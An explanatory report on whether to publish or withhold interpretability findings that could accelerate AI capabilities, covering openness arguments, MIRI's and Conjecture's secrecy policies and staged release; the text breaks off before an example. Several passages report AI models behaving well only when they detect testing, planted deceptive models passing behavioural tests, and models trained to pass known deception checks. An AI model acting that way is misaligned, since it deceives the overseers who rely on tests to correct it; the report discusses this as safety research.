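# When to Withhold or Review Interpretability Findings That Could Speed Up AI Capabilities

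## What interpretability research is and why publishing it is disputed

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic training process sets the numbers that govern those steps, which are called parameters. Developers design this process but do not choose what the network learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

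*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to look inside neural networks back to work in the 1980s on how networks represent concepts. Its history continues with a 2014 study that showed visually what the parts of an image classifier respond to, and the 2020 "circuits" programme, which treated a network as a set of understandable parts joined by understandable algorithms. By mid-2024, researchers could extract candidate parts from language models with billions of parameters.

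Researchers do much of this work to make AI safer. But knowing how a network functions is also useful to anyone who wants to build a stronger one, so researchers disagree about whether to publish all their findings. Here, "capabilities" means what an AI system can do and how cheaply developers can train and run it.

### What the researchers do and what they produce

Most of the dispute concerns "mechanistic" interpretability, which explains a network by identifying its internal components and what each one does. Sharkey and colleagues compare it to reverse engineering an engine. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposal. The first step is hard because single neurons, which seem like the natural units, often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers commonly address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses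 the activity of the first as a much larger set of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally represents one thing. Other researchers start with a concept and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

The induction head is one component whose function researchers have worked out. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head finds the earlier "cat", picks up the token that followed it, and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two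 heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head copies into each token some information about the token before it, and the later head uses that information to find what followed the current token last time. The rule works on random sequences too, so the model cannot simply have memorised common phrases.

Olsson and colleagues then studied how much this small mechanism contributes to a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They followed 34 models through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, the models abruptly got better at using earlier text, and induction heads formed during the same short period. The team had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability in small models made only of attention heads, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

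The field produces explanations of this kind, tools (autoencoders, probes, and the software that runs them), and methods that act on a model directly. To use a "steering vector", for example, researchers record a model's internal activity on examples of a behaviour they want and examples of one they do not, average the difference, and add the result to the model's activity while it generates text. Barez and colleagues give the case of a medical chatbot that drops sound advice as soon as the patient objects, which steering can correct. Steering vectors often work less well on inputs unlike the ones they came from. More recently, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text.

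### Why safety researchers want it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that many of the risks of AI follow from its opacity. Developers who cannot see how a model works cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful actions, and they struggle to rule them out.

Tests of outward behaviour cannot always show whether a model is aligned. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. This could mean that the model behaves well in general, or only when it can tell it is being tested. To help auditors distinguish between the two, Anthropic's researchers steered the model's internal activity away from awareness of being tested. Barez and colleagues cite a related result in which models with planted deceptive behaviour passed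 standard behavioural tests, but researchers could detect the deception from the models' internal activity.

Interpretability tools are still weak, which affects how much publishing a finding improves safety. Barez and colleagues warn that a team may examine a fraction of a model's computation, find no mechanism for deception, and wrongly conclude that none exists. They also report that current mechanistic tools have not clearly improved the performance of automated auditing agents.

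### How the same knowledge could raise capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, including "improved network design". By that definition, building better networks is one of the field's aims. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers. They group the uses of interpretability under alignment, capability and efficiency, and the last two both count as capabilities in this report. The survey establishes that researchers are trying to improve models through interpretability, but not whether their attempts have made leading systems stronger.

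One way interpretability research could speed up AI capabilities is by improving architecture, the basic plan of a network. An engineer who knows what a component does can try to build one that does it better or more efficiently. Induction heads are the usual example, since later designs drew on them. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) openly recommends this use. It cites evidence that reinforcement learning may leave part of a model's depth unused, and proposes that designers of new training algorithms and architectures act on that evidence.

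Interpretability research can also help developers train models. Developers normally track a model's error, which can stay flat while important changes happen inside the model. In grokking, for example, a model first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to handle new ones. Zhang and colleagues describe internal measurements that reveal the mechanism for handling new examples as it forms during this apparent standstill. An engineer could use them to decide whether to keep paying for the run. They also describe ways to improve a model on a task by adjusting less than 1% of it.

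Interpretability can also reduce the computation and memory needed for inference (running a trained model). If researchers can show that certain layers contribute little to an answer, the model can skip them. If only some attention heads retrieve information from far back in a long document, the others can work with less memory.

The last route is through people. Clear accounts of how language models work attract students and teach them skills that AI companies want, and those students are free to leave safety research. But an interesting safety paper may equally draw an academic away from capabilities work.

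Interpretability research is hard to divide into safety and capabilities work by method. The same steering technique can stop a chatbot from flattering a patient and, in work that Zhang and colleagues review, has made a reasoning model go back and correct itself more often. The second result plausibly counts as both safety and capabilities research.

### Two harms that are easy to confuse

A publication could do harm in two ways. One is misuse, where a bad actor uses a specific finding to do damage. Barez and colleagues warn, for instance, that published analyses of a model's safeguards can make those safeguards easier to remove. The other is general acceleration, where the finding helps the whole field build more capable systems sooner. In this report, "capability spillover" means any increase in capabilities that comes from research done for another purpose. Writers on AI safety forums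 call it a "capabilities externality".

Published findings can speed up AI progress in general without anyone misusing them. For example, a company's engineers might read that a certain component matters for processing long documents, build a more efficient version, and use it to improve their next model. This is lawful and ordinary work. It counts as a harm only if AI is advancing faster than the means of keeping it safe, so that each advance uses up time that safety research needs. People who reject that premise will see the better model as a success.

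The usual remedy for misuse can further speed up AI capabilities. Barez and colleagues advise anyone who finds a weakness in a deployed model to work with its developer on a repair before publishing the details. That is sensible for a weakness, but when a finding would improve training or cut the cost of inference, the developer is the party best placed to exploit it. Barez and colleagues also conclude that dual use does not justify restricting interpretability research, but they reach that conclusion in a discussion of attackers and safeguards. They do not include faster capability progress among their four classes of risk from interpretability, which are false confidence, failure in deployment, malicious exploitation, and money better spent elsewhere.

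The term "dual use" has a more exact history in biology. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, sets out the definitions that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US government advisory panel, proposed in 2007. Dual-use research is legitimate research that may yield information someone could misuse to threaten public health or other aspects of national security. Nearly all of biology fits that description, so the board defined a narrower class called dual-use research of concern (DURC). Research belongs to this class if scientists can reasonably expect, from what they know at the time, that someone could directly misuse its results to threaten public health, agriculture, animals, the environment or material.

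The life sciences have the longest record of civilian review because the anthrax letters of 2001 drew attention to what an attacker might learn from published biology, and scientists feared harsher government controls if they did not act. By early 2004, a group of 32 journal editors had agreed to screen papers for security risks, the US National Academies had recommended reviewing seven kinds of experiment before they begin, and the NSABB existed. The NSABB's best-known case is the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011–2012. The rules are still changing, and *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that scientists are divided over the latest US policy.

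This record concerns misuse, while the interpretability dispute is mostly about acceleration. The NSABB's definition of DURC covers research that could be "directly" misapplied. Using a method for cheaper inference as intended is not misapplying it, so a reviewer working from that definition would have no reason to stop it. Biology can still teach a good deal about how review works in practice, such as who notices a risky result and what a delay achieves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) summarises a 2020 argument by Shevlane and Dafoe that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the structure of the field. They cautioned against carrying the norms of software security wholesale into AI, and the same caution applies to norms from virology.

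### The choices open to an author

A researcher who suspects that a result could speed up capabilities has options besides publishing it or staying silent. These options affect the two harms differently.

| Choice | Effect on misuse | Effect on general acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Do not do the work | Leaves nothing to misuse, unless another group does the same work | Prevents spillover on the same condition, and gives up the safety benefit |
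| Keep the result in the team | Limits the risk to insiders and leaks | Stops the spread, unless the team's own employer builds models |
| Share it with a trusted circle | Depends on the discretion of every member | Depends also on where the members work |
| Publish with details removed | Raises the skill needed to repeat the work | Does little if the bare idea is the useful part |
| Publish late | Gives developers time to repair a weakness | Gains at most the length of the delay, and less if others find the result first |
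| Publish in full | Informs attackers and defenders together | Lets everyone build on the result, safety researchers included |

Authors can combine these options, for example by showing a result to a few colleagues first and publishing it some months later. The option at the top of the table is easy to forget because authors usually consider publication when the work is finished. Some interpretability researchers think this option matters most, because if a result would be too dangerous to publish, a different project would probably have been the better choice.

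Interpretability researchers sometimes publish very openly. Anthropic's interpretability team posts even preliminary findings in its *Circuits Updates* (2026), and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Safety researchers accept some limits on sharing in other areas. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, as opposed to testing for them, could be sensitive to share.

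There are three main positions on publishing interpretability research. Advocates of openness would publish almost everything, because they expect the small safety field to gain more from shared results than the much larger capabilities field does. Advocates of closure would keep the strongest results within trusted groups, because they expect any understanding deep enough to make AI safe to also make it far more powerful. A middle group would sort results by their likely effect on capabilities, publish most of them at once, and release the rest in stages. Few people in any group would knowingly publish a method for achieving a large capability gain. The groups disagree about how often interpretability research produces one, and whether researchers would recognise it in time.

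## The case for publishing almost everything

Much of the argument for openness comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) sets out the considerations and includes opinions from several of the pair's colleagues. One colleague, who signed only as Richard, thought it "really straightforwardly good" to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He ranked the danger so low among AI worries that he suspected critics of following a moral rule against helping capabilities, without weighing how much difference publication would make.

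Neel Nanda, who by 2025 led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thought that getting good at interpretability was crucial to alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), that researchers were not yet good at it, and that secrecy would slow them down. He wanted a large field, which would have to include academics who are excited about more capable AI, so he considered "do no harm" an "unrealistically high standard".

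Hobbhahn and Chan prefer to sort results by risk, but they also give reasons to publish by default. Alignment probably needs many people building on each other's work, and people outside the small circles that share private drafts can't build on work they haven't seen. Publications help new researchers find jobs and show academics that the field exists. Authors who expect outside readers also check their findings more carefully.

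### A small field gains more from each result

One commenter argued that publishing must help interpretability progress relative to capabilities, because far fewer people work on it. Nanda estimated that the interpretability field had "a couple of hundred people" in 2025. Suppose there are 200 interpretability researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, and that a published result saves each field ten researcher-years of work. That saves 5% of a year's work for interpretability and 0.05% for capabilities.

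If safety researchers need to finish a certain amount of work before dangerous systems arrive, whether they finish in time depends on how fast safety research moves relative to capabilities research. Publishing then helps whenever it speeds up safety research by a larger percentage than capabilities research, even though dangerous systems arrive slightly sooner.

But better interpretability research does not help legislatures and standards bodies prepare faster, so they lose preparation time if advanced capabilities arrive earlier. With the numbers above, the loss is trivial, since 0.05% of ten years is less than two days. It becomes serious only if a publication speeds up capabilities much more than that.

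A single finding could do so, because its benefit need not be a fixed amount of saved labour, as the example assumes. A method that cuts the cost of training by 10% does so for every company that adopts it, however many people work there. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. They suggest that a breakthrough in understanding it could greatly improve interpretability, but might also cut the computation that transformers, the standard design for language models, need by a factor of ten. They expect a few findings of this kind to account for most of the good and harm that publishing does. The relative-progress argument is therefore convincing for an ordinary paper but much weaker for a rare, important one.

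Defenders of openness in the thread replied that accidental breakthroughs are unlikely. They argued that many skilled people already struggle to get more performance out of training, so researchers who are not trying to will seldom manage it. A sceptic answered that the physicists who first studied nuclear fission were not working on weapons either. The defenders accepted that someone with a specific reason to expect a capability gain should perhaps hold the result back, but they objected to general caution about the whole field.

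Supporters of publishing also pointed out that by 2023 interpretability had led to few known capability gains. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that this may only show that the tools were too weak to be useful for anything. Nanda largely agreed. He thought interpretability had done little for either capabilities or alignment so far, and that if it succeeded it would probably help both. If the tools were too weak, the lack of past gains is poor evidence about what stronger tools would do.

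Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, argued that many techniques that make a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task, so capabilities researchers have little use for them even if the techniques work well. He thought it especially important to publish these, though he noted exceptions, including tools for editing models.

An academic at the University of Melbourne wanted to use publication to recruit colleagues away from capabilities work, reasoning that they would publish in one field or the other. But the academic also expected these recruits to drift towards dual-use topics, and another commenter warned that capabilities researchers would give the most prestige to the work that helped them most.

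### Tools improve when many people use them

A pseudonymous commenter, 1a3orn, made a different argument in reply to Nate Soares (2023), whose post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* urged researchers to keep major capability insights private. 1a3orn thought people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they picture interpretability as a theory that one big insight will complete. A small closed group might find such an insight, but interpretability also produces software, which gets better because people use it. Cars, guns and free neural network libraries all improved through thousands of small changes, many prompted by users' complaints, and a closed group has too few users to improve its software this way.

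1a3orn accepted that good public interpretability tools would probably speed up capabilities, and compared two possible worlds five years on. In one, capabilities are six months further ahead, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does so to improve them. In the other, capabilities are six months behind and the tools do not exist. 1a3orn preferred the first. The six months illustrates a speedup 1a3orn would accept, and 1a3orn did not estimate how large the actual speedup would be.

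Nanda's history of sparse autoencoders, given in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, fits this account of how tools improve. Two groups published papers applying them to language models at about the same time. Other researchers then discovered that if an autoencoder had one feature for words that start with E and another for "elephant", the E feature might fail to activate on "elephant" because the "elephant" feature already implied the E. Another group changed the training method to reduce the problem.

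Nanda's team released a large set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, an open Google model, to make good research easier for others. Training them took about as much computation as training GPT-3, which few outside groups could afford. The team later found that simple probes were much better than autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and published that result too, partly to persuade other researchers to spend less effort on autoencoders.

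Public tools are less certain to make advanced AI easier to understand. One commenter objected that someone could build a powerful system from well-understood parts and still not understand the system. Hobbhahn and Chan expect engineers to take any design that is more interpretable and modify it by trial and error until it is hard to interpret again. Soares granted that sharing could in principle bring powerful AI sooner and still improve the odds of a good outcome, but doubted that it would in practice.

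The argument is also stronger for releasing tools than for publishing every discovery. Software needs many users, but a researcher can release a tool and still withhold a particular discovery made with it.

### Outsiders need the methods to check the claims

Interpretability researchers can easily deceive themselves, because several explanations often fit the same evidence. Nanda gave his own work as an example. He and his colleagues studied how tiny networks learn a mathematical operation, found evidence for his hypothesis and published it. A second paper showed that they had missed important parts of the mechanism, and a third, which Nanda thinks he believes, found that both earlier accounts were incomplete.

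Mistakes of this kind matter more when a safety claim depends on them. In one well-known experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get there. Later work suggested that the edit had added a much stronger association with Rome rather than replacing the original fact. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". Nanda thinks many methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge also only suppress it, which an attacker can undo more easily than rebuild knowledge that has been removed. Outsiders who do not know which method a company used will struggle to tell whether its model has forgotten anything.

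Still, publishing a method does not by itself let outsiders check a company's results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Other researchers can try the technique on open models they have trained to recognise tests, but to check the 8% figure they would need access to Claude's internals. Anthropic could give that access to a few independent auditors without publishing anything. The need for scrutiny is therefore a strong reason to disclose methods to an independent party, but a weaker reason to publish them.

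Full publication can make some safety tests less reliable. Hobbhahn and Chan worry that developers will train models against published methods for detecting deception, and end up with models that pass the known tests but deceive in ways nobody has thought to test. They recommend keeping some tests in reserve.

### Choosing the research matters more than deciding what to publish

Nanda, among others, thinks a result too harmful to publish probably came from the wrong project. He therefore cared less about publication norms than about which projects researchers choose and what the field admires. He hoped the field would reward rigorous understanding over improvements to models.

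Nanda did think it was worth asking before publication whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to the understanding of models. He would not try to trace indirect effects, such as a paper drawing people into AI or a basic insight that others later build on, because he thought they were too hard to predict and that worrying about them leads to paralysis. He would publish work on superposition, for instance, because he considered the problem important enough to justify the effect on capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan use superposition to illustrate how much a single publication could speed up capabilities.

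Direct effects are hard to separate from indirect ones, though. Nanda gave induction heads as an example of a direct effect on capabilities, but the paper on them presented a basic insight that others later built on. As Nanda acknowledged, researchers also cannot always foresee what a project will find, so choosing projects well reduces the number of difficult publication decisions but does not eliminate them.

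He was most dismissive of worry among beginners. He often met people working alone on a first project who were very stressed about causing harm. He thought such projects were unlikely to produce good research, "let alone accidentally produce a real capabilities advance". Hobbhahn and Chan agree, and tell anyone still concerned to ask a more senior researcher. If fear drives these people away, the field loses future researchers and prevents almost no harm.

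This advice assumes that beginners' work is weak, which is less true than it used to be. In 2025 Nanda said that language models were speeding up newcomers more than experts, and that his latest group of trainees was notably more productive than earlier ones. Those trainees had a mentor to consult, but beginners who work alone with the same tools may not have one, so the advice to ask someone senior has become more important.

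### What researchers said in 2025 and 2026

Nanda has since become less worried about capability gains. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, he rejected "isn't this capabilities work?" as a criticism of safety research. Safety researchers want models that do what people ask, and customers will pay for that. Nanda would be more inclined to criticise a safety project that could not make models more useful, with exceptions for work such as testing models for dangers. He asks whether a project advances safety more than general capabilities, and thinks one that greatly advances both might be excellent.

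The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that companies would pay for commercially useful safety work anyway. Nanda replied that companies tend to fix problems late and in a hurry, usually by adding training examples, and that he did not expect this to work for deception. He was discussing which projects to choose, but someone who holds this view has little reason to withhold a safety result just because it also improves models.

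He once hoped that interpretability researchers might understand nearly everything important inside a model, but he no longer considers that realistic. In late 2025 his team announced it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems. If he is right about the field's limits, it will produce fewer insights deep enough to transform capabilities, which weakens the case for secrecy, but it will also do less for safety than its founders hoped, so there is less to gain from sharing.

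Some researchers dislike this change of direction. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when researchers judge their work by measured results, they stop pursuing understanding. Nanda himself warned in 2023 against a field "where the goal is to make a number go up". But his team mostly measures safety results, such as whether researchers can discover a model's hidden goal, so the change does not necessarily push the field towards capabilities.

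Many researchers continue to publish. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues released a list of open problems that anyone can use to choose a project. The list has authors from Google DeepMind, the interpretability start-up Goodfire and several universities.

Others publish because they want better models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) urges the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. He credits close study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". People who welcome faster progress will count that in favour of openness. But it is awkward for those who defend openness on safety grounds, because their relative-progress argument depends on interpretability not being especially useful for building stronger AI.

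## The case for keeping the strongest results within trusted groups

Publishing interpretability research could help safety more than capabilities today, but not once the tools get much better. Nate Soares, who in 2023 led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment non-profit, holds roughly this view. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he supports interpretability research and guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thinks the field needs to grow, which keeping research private would hinder. But he predicts that if researchers ever learn enough to make a real difference to safety, they will find serious capability gains first, and will need to start working privately before then.

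The case for keeping the strongest results within trusted groups depends on interpretability improving capabilities before it improves safety. If the safety benefits came first, researchers could publish those and keep later results private. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that pointing a powerful system at a chosen goal is probably harder than building one, so anyone who can do the first will have worked out most of the second along the way. Someone replying to Soares argued that engineers have mostly improved networks by changing the design and seeing what works, but as models make each trial more expensive, developers may turn to interpretability for ideas.

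Soares concedes that closure slows research and that he has no good solution, and he leaves the decision to the researchers themselves. He also thinks that anyone who wants AI insights kept private should start with direct capabilities research, long before interpretability. Some capabilities research has become private, though not necessarily for his reasons. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research* complained in January 2023 that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work. When companies publish less about their own methods, a competitor stands to learn more from open safety research.

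### Does useful understanding always bring capability gains?

Like Nanda, Lucius, a contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, attributed the lack of capability gains so far to weak tools, but he made a stronger claim. He expected that to align a language model properly, researchers would need to understand enough to write one by hand in ordinary code, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Engineers found today's designs largely by guesswork, so he saw little sign that these designs were near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. Someone who understood them that well could probably improve them a great deal. If he is right, a tool too weak to improve capabilities is also too weak to help much with alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan also think it likely that the more useful a tool is for alignment, the more useful it is for capabilities.

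This follows only if alignment needs such deep understanding, and some safety work needs much less. Anthropic's researchers could steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness of being tested, although nobody understands Claude well enough to write it by hand. Lucius might answer that we should expect this kind of modest help from weak tools, and that it will not be enough for much more capable models. Nobody knows how much understanding aligning those models will take.

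Understanding a system does not always make it possible to improve its performance, either. Soares himself gave an example in MIRI's *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the errors can build up. Interval arithmetic tracks a lower and an upper bound through every step. For example, if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. Working out this method takes careful thought about rounding errors, but the method only guarantees how large the error can be and does not make calculations faster. A theory of alignment might be like that, or it might be like probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares found both outcomes plausible and thought it very hard to tell in advance which to expect.

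Stephen Casper observes that interpretable networks often perform worse, which also partly undercuts Lucius's claim. His examples include splitting a network into modules and forcing its information through a narrow bottleneck. But these techniques change a network to make it readable, whereas Lucius was writing about understanding the designs that already work best. Developers also have little reason to adopt a weaker design, so the safety benefit may never reach the models that matter most.

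A better counterexample would be a method that works on the strongest existing models and solves a hard safety problem, such as reliably detecting deception, but remains useless to training teams after they have tried for years to exploit it. If training teams instead adopt each new auditing method soon after it starts to work, Lucius's claim will look much stronger.

Even if safety and capability benefits rise together, some projects may yield far more of one than the other. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a fundamental insight into why a network's concepts overlap to help capabilities more than a method that merely separates them. Magdalena Wache's post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* cites H3, a network architecture partly inspired by the induction heads paper, as a sign that understanding leads to capability gains. One commenter on the post blamed the breadth of Anthropic's research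 and contrasted it with a narrower project on models' values that had produced a steering method. Another replied that broad research is more likely to help with problems nobody knew to look for. Lucius's claim is therefore plausible as a tendency, which is a reason to be cautious with deep, general results but not to close the whole field.

The acceptable amount of spillover also depends on how hard alignment is. Thomas Kwa, who spent a year on a MIRI project, makes this point with a graph in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Suppose dangerous AI arrives after 100 steps of capabilities progress, and a research programme gains one step of alignment for every step of capabilities it causes. The programme succeeds if alignment takes 80 steps, but if alignment takes 150, it fails and uses up time that slower research with less spillover needed. Soares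 thinks alignment is extremely hard, so a given amount of spillover worries him more than it would an optimist.

### What closure would require

Soares proposes a network of researchers across organisations who share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he imagined a large and thriving community that would keep this promise until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. He admitted that he would need "magic coordination powers" to create it.

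One commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* proposed that researchers "go dark" once they felt they were getting somewhere, and then work only with people who had signed non-disclosure agreements or given their word. Their network would keep central lists of trusted people and organisations, agree on levels of security, and perhaps run a forum off the public internet. Lucius wanted researchers to build these habits early, because building them later would take up time when it was scarcest. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research* suggests adding a non-compete agreement, which could stop members from taking what they learn to a rival employer.

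*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recommends learning from military research but using looser rules, because no adversary is trying very hard to get in. That reason may hold for ordinary interpretability results, but a method that made training much cheaper would be worth stealing.

A non-disclosure agreement controls whom members tell, but the promise not to use results for capabilities is harder to keep, because some of the largest interpretability teams belong to companies that build models. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one commenter suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to produce insights useful for capabilities, while another thought it probably chose its research with almost complete freedom. A closed network would have to decide whether to admit a team whose employer had not made the promise. Excluding such teams would deprive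 the network of many of the field's best-equipped researchers, but admitting them would mean relying on them to keep secrets from their own colleagues.

### MIRI and Conjecture tried it

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that researchers who worried that an idea might help capabilities were avoiding whole areas of thought, and that they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats. The policy let them share ideas with colleagues first and consider the risks only before a wider release. Soares also thought that outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas, and that explaining them took time away from research.

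Soares also acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, that other researchers would benefit less from its work, and that secrecy would bring social and administrative burdens. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the policy, if only because others would learn from its consequences.

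Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. MIRI gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, so any speedup from secrecy had not been enough. But this failure is weak evidence about closed interpretability research, because there was no open version of the project to compare it with and because MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI, as an alternative to today's neural networks.

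Outsiders learned less from the experiment than Clark had hoped. Most of MIRI's research was still private by default at the end of 2020, and *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it failed. Because so much of the research was private, outsiders also cannot tell whether the policy prevented any capability gains.

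Kwa's is the best account from inside a closed MIRI project. From September 2022 he worked in a small team that Soares loosely mentored. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought the ideas were close to capability insights. The team needed his approval to pass on the ideas he did share, but could decide for itself whether to share its own. Members found it hard to tell the two apart, since the project's purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Kwa says that before sharing anything they would have needed a long conversation about where each idea had come from, which discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares later said he had left these decisions to one team member, Vivek Hebbar, but that the others had perhaps not understood this.

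Kwa concluded that the team had been too secretive. A teammate, Jeremy Gillen, found the rules basically reasonable and learned a lot, though he too said the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. MIRI has since prioritized policy and public communication over research because it thinks alignment research is very unlikely to advance quickly enough. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI puts more hope in an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

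Conjecture, an AI safety company founded by Connor Leahy, wrote more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covers information that could speed up the arrival of highly capable AI. The policy sorts projects into three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, members of agreed groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Each secret or private project has a list of who knows about it, and a coordinator, initially Leahy, has access to all of them. Staff sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose. A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

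The policy's strictness is based on simple arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%. This assumes that people leak independently, but it shows a problem with Soares's large closed community. With 200 members, about the size Nanda gave for the interpretability field in 2025, the chance would be only 13% even if each member were 99% reliable. A network could limit the damage by dividing its secrets among small groups, as Conjecture did, but then its members would no longer share freely.

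Conjecture's policy defines who may know a secret much more precisely than what should be secret. It gives five examples of information to protect, all about training networks faster. One is the mere fact that Conjecture is interested in using a published technique. In other cases, the project leader and the coordinator decide, and any technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts out secret. Conjecture planned to review the rules every quarter, but much less is public about how they worked than about how MIRI's did. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

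### Lost help, weaker checking and no clear moment to close

Closed groups lose collaborators, and Soares accepted in 2018 that MIRI would too. He argued that a few people thinking without distraction often make the early conceptual advances in a science. That may be true of theory, but it does not help with software that improves through wide use. Someone replying to his 2023 post warned that if cautious researchers withdraw, the people who go on sharing may be those who assume alignment will be solved without deliberate effort, and they may then build the systems that advance fastest.

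Closed groups also hear criticism late. Kwa says his team finally spoke to an outside researcher, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier had he known about them. But the team got this criticism in a private conversation, which a closed group could arrange from the start if its rules made it easy to talk to reviewers. Private reviewers are still fewer than public readers, and a group that chooses its own reviewers may choose people who already agree with it.

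The hardest problem is knowing when to stop sharing results publicly. Soares wants the field to do this before it reaches major capability gains, but he does not say how researchers would recognise that they were near that point. Kwa suggests that a group work in public until it starts producing impressive results, then go private. This would avoid much needless secrecy, and it works if progress is gradual, as he expects. It fails if the first impressive result is itself dangerous, or if earlier papers contain most of what others need to reproduce it.

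Waiting to see where a result leads may not help either. In 2018 Soares favoured long delays because he thought the uses of a basic insight might take five or ten years to emerge. He also thought spillover mattered less if highly capable AI was near, because MIRI's ideas would then have no time to influence how developers built it. That reasoning applies less to interpretability, because researchers study the kind of network that companies already build, and an engineer could try out a finding on the next model. Conjecture made doubtful projects secret from the start, so it did not have to recognise the right moment to restrict them, but this also hid many projects that would have turned out to be harmless.

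## The case for sorting results and releasing some in stages

Hobbhahn and Chan propose deciding result by result, an approach they call "differential publishing", whereas Conjecture made whole projects secret from the start. Researchers would first show results with high potential to advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and would publish the rest widely.

They describe four levels of release. The most limited is a private document shared with people trusted to keep it confidential, which usually excludes newcomers. The next is a post on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, which probably have a higher share of readers who care about alignment than any other public venue. A preprint reaches academics, who seldom count blog posts as research. A paper at a major conference reaches the widest and most mixed audience. However, researchers cannot always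 control how widely a result spreads. Neel Nanda's work on grokking spread among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

Hobbhahn and Chan think most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems. If so, a private document can deliver much of the safety value, and most of the extra readers reached by wider release care more about capabilities. But some of them are future recruits or useful critics.

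If a few decisions account for most of the effect, as the pair expect, a good record on minor papers gives little reassurance. Suppose a team publishes five results, each with a 10% chance of doing serious harm. There is a 59% chance that none of them does, and the team might then treat a sixth, more important result too casually.

### Choosing a release level

This advice can be stated as an exact rule, which is to choose the release level r with the largest S(r) − C(r), where S(r) is the estimated safety value and C(r) is the estimated capability harm. Both are expected values (averages weighted by probability) in the same unit. C(r) counts only harm that would not have happened without the release.

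Here is an invented example:

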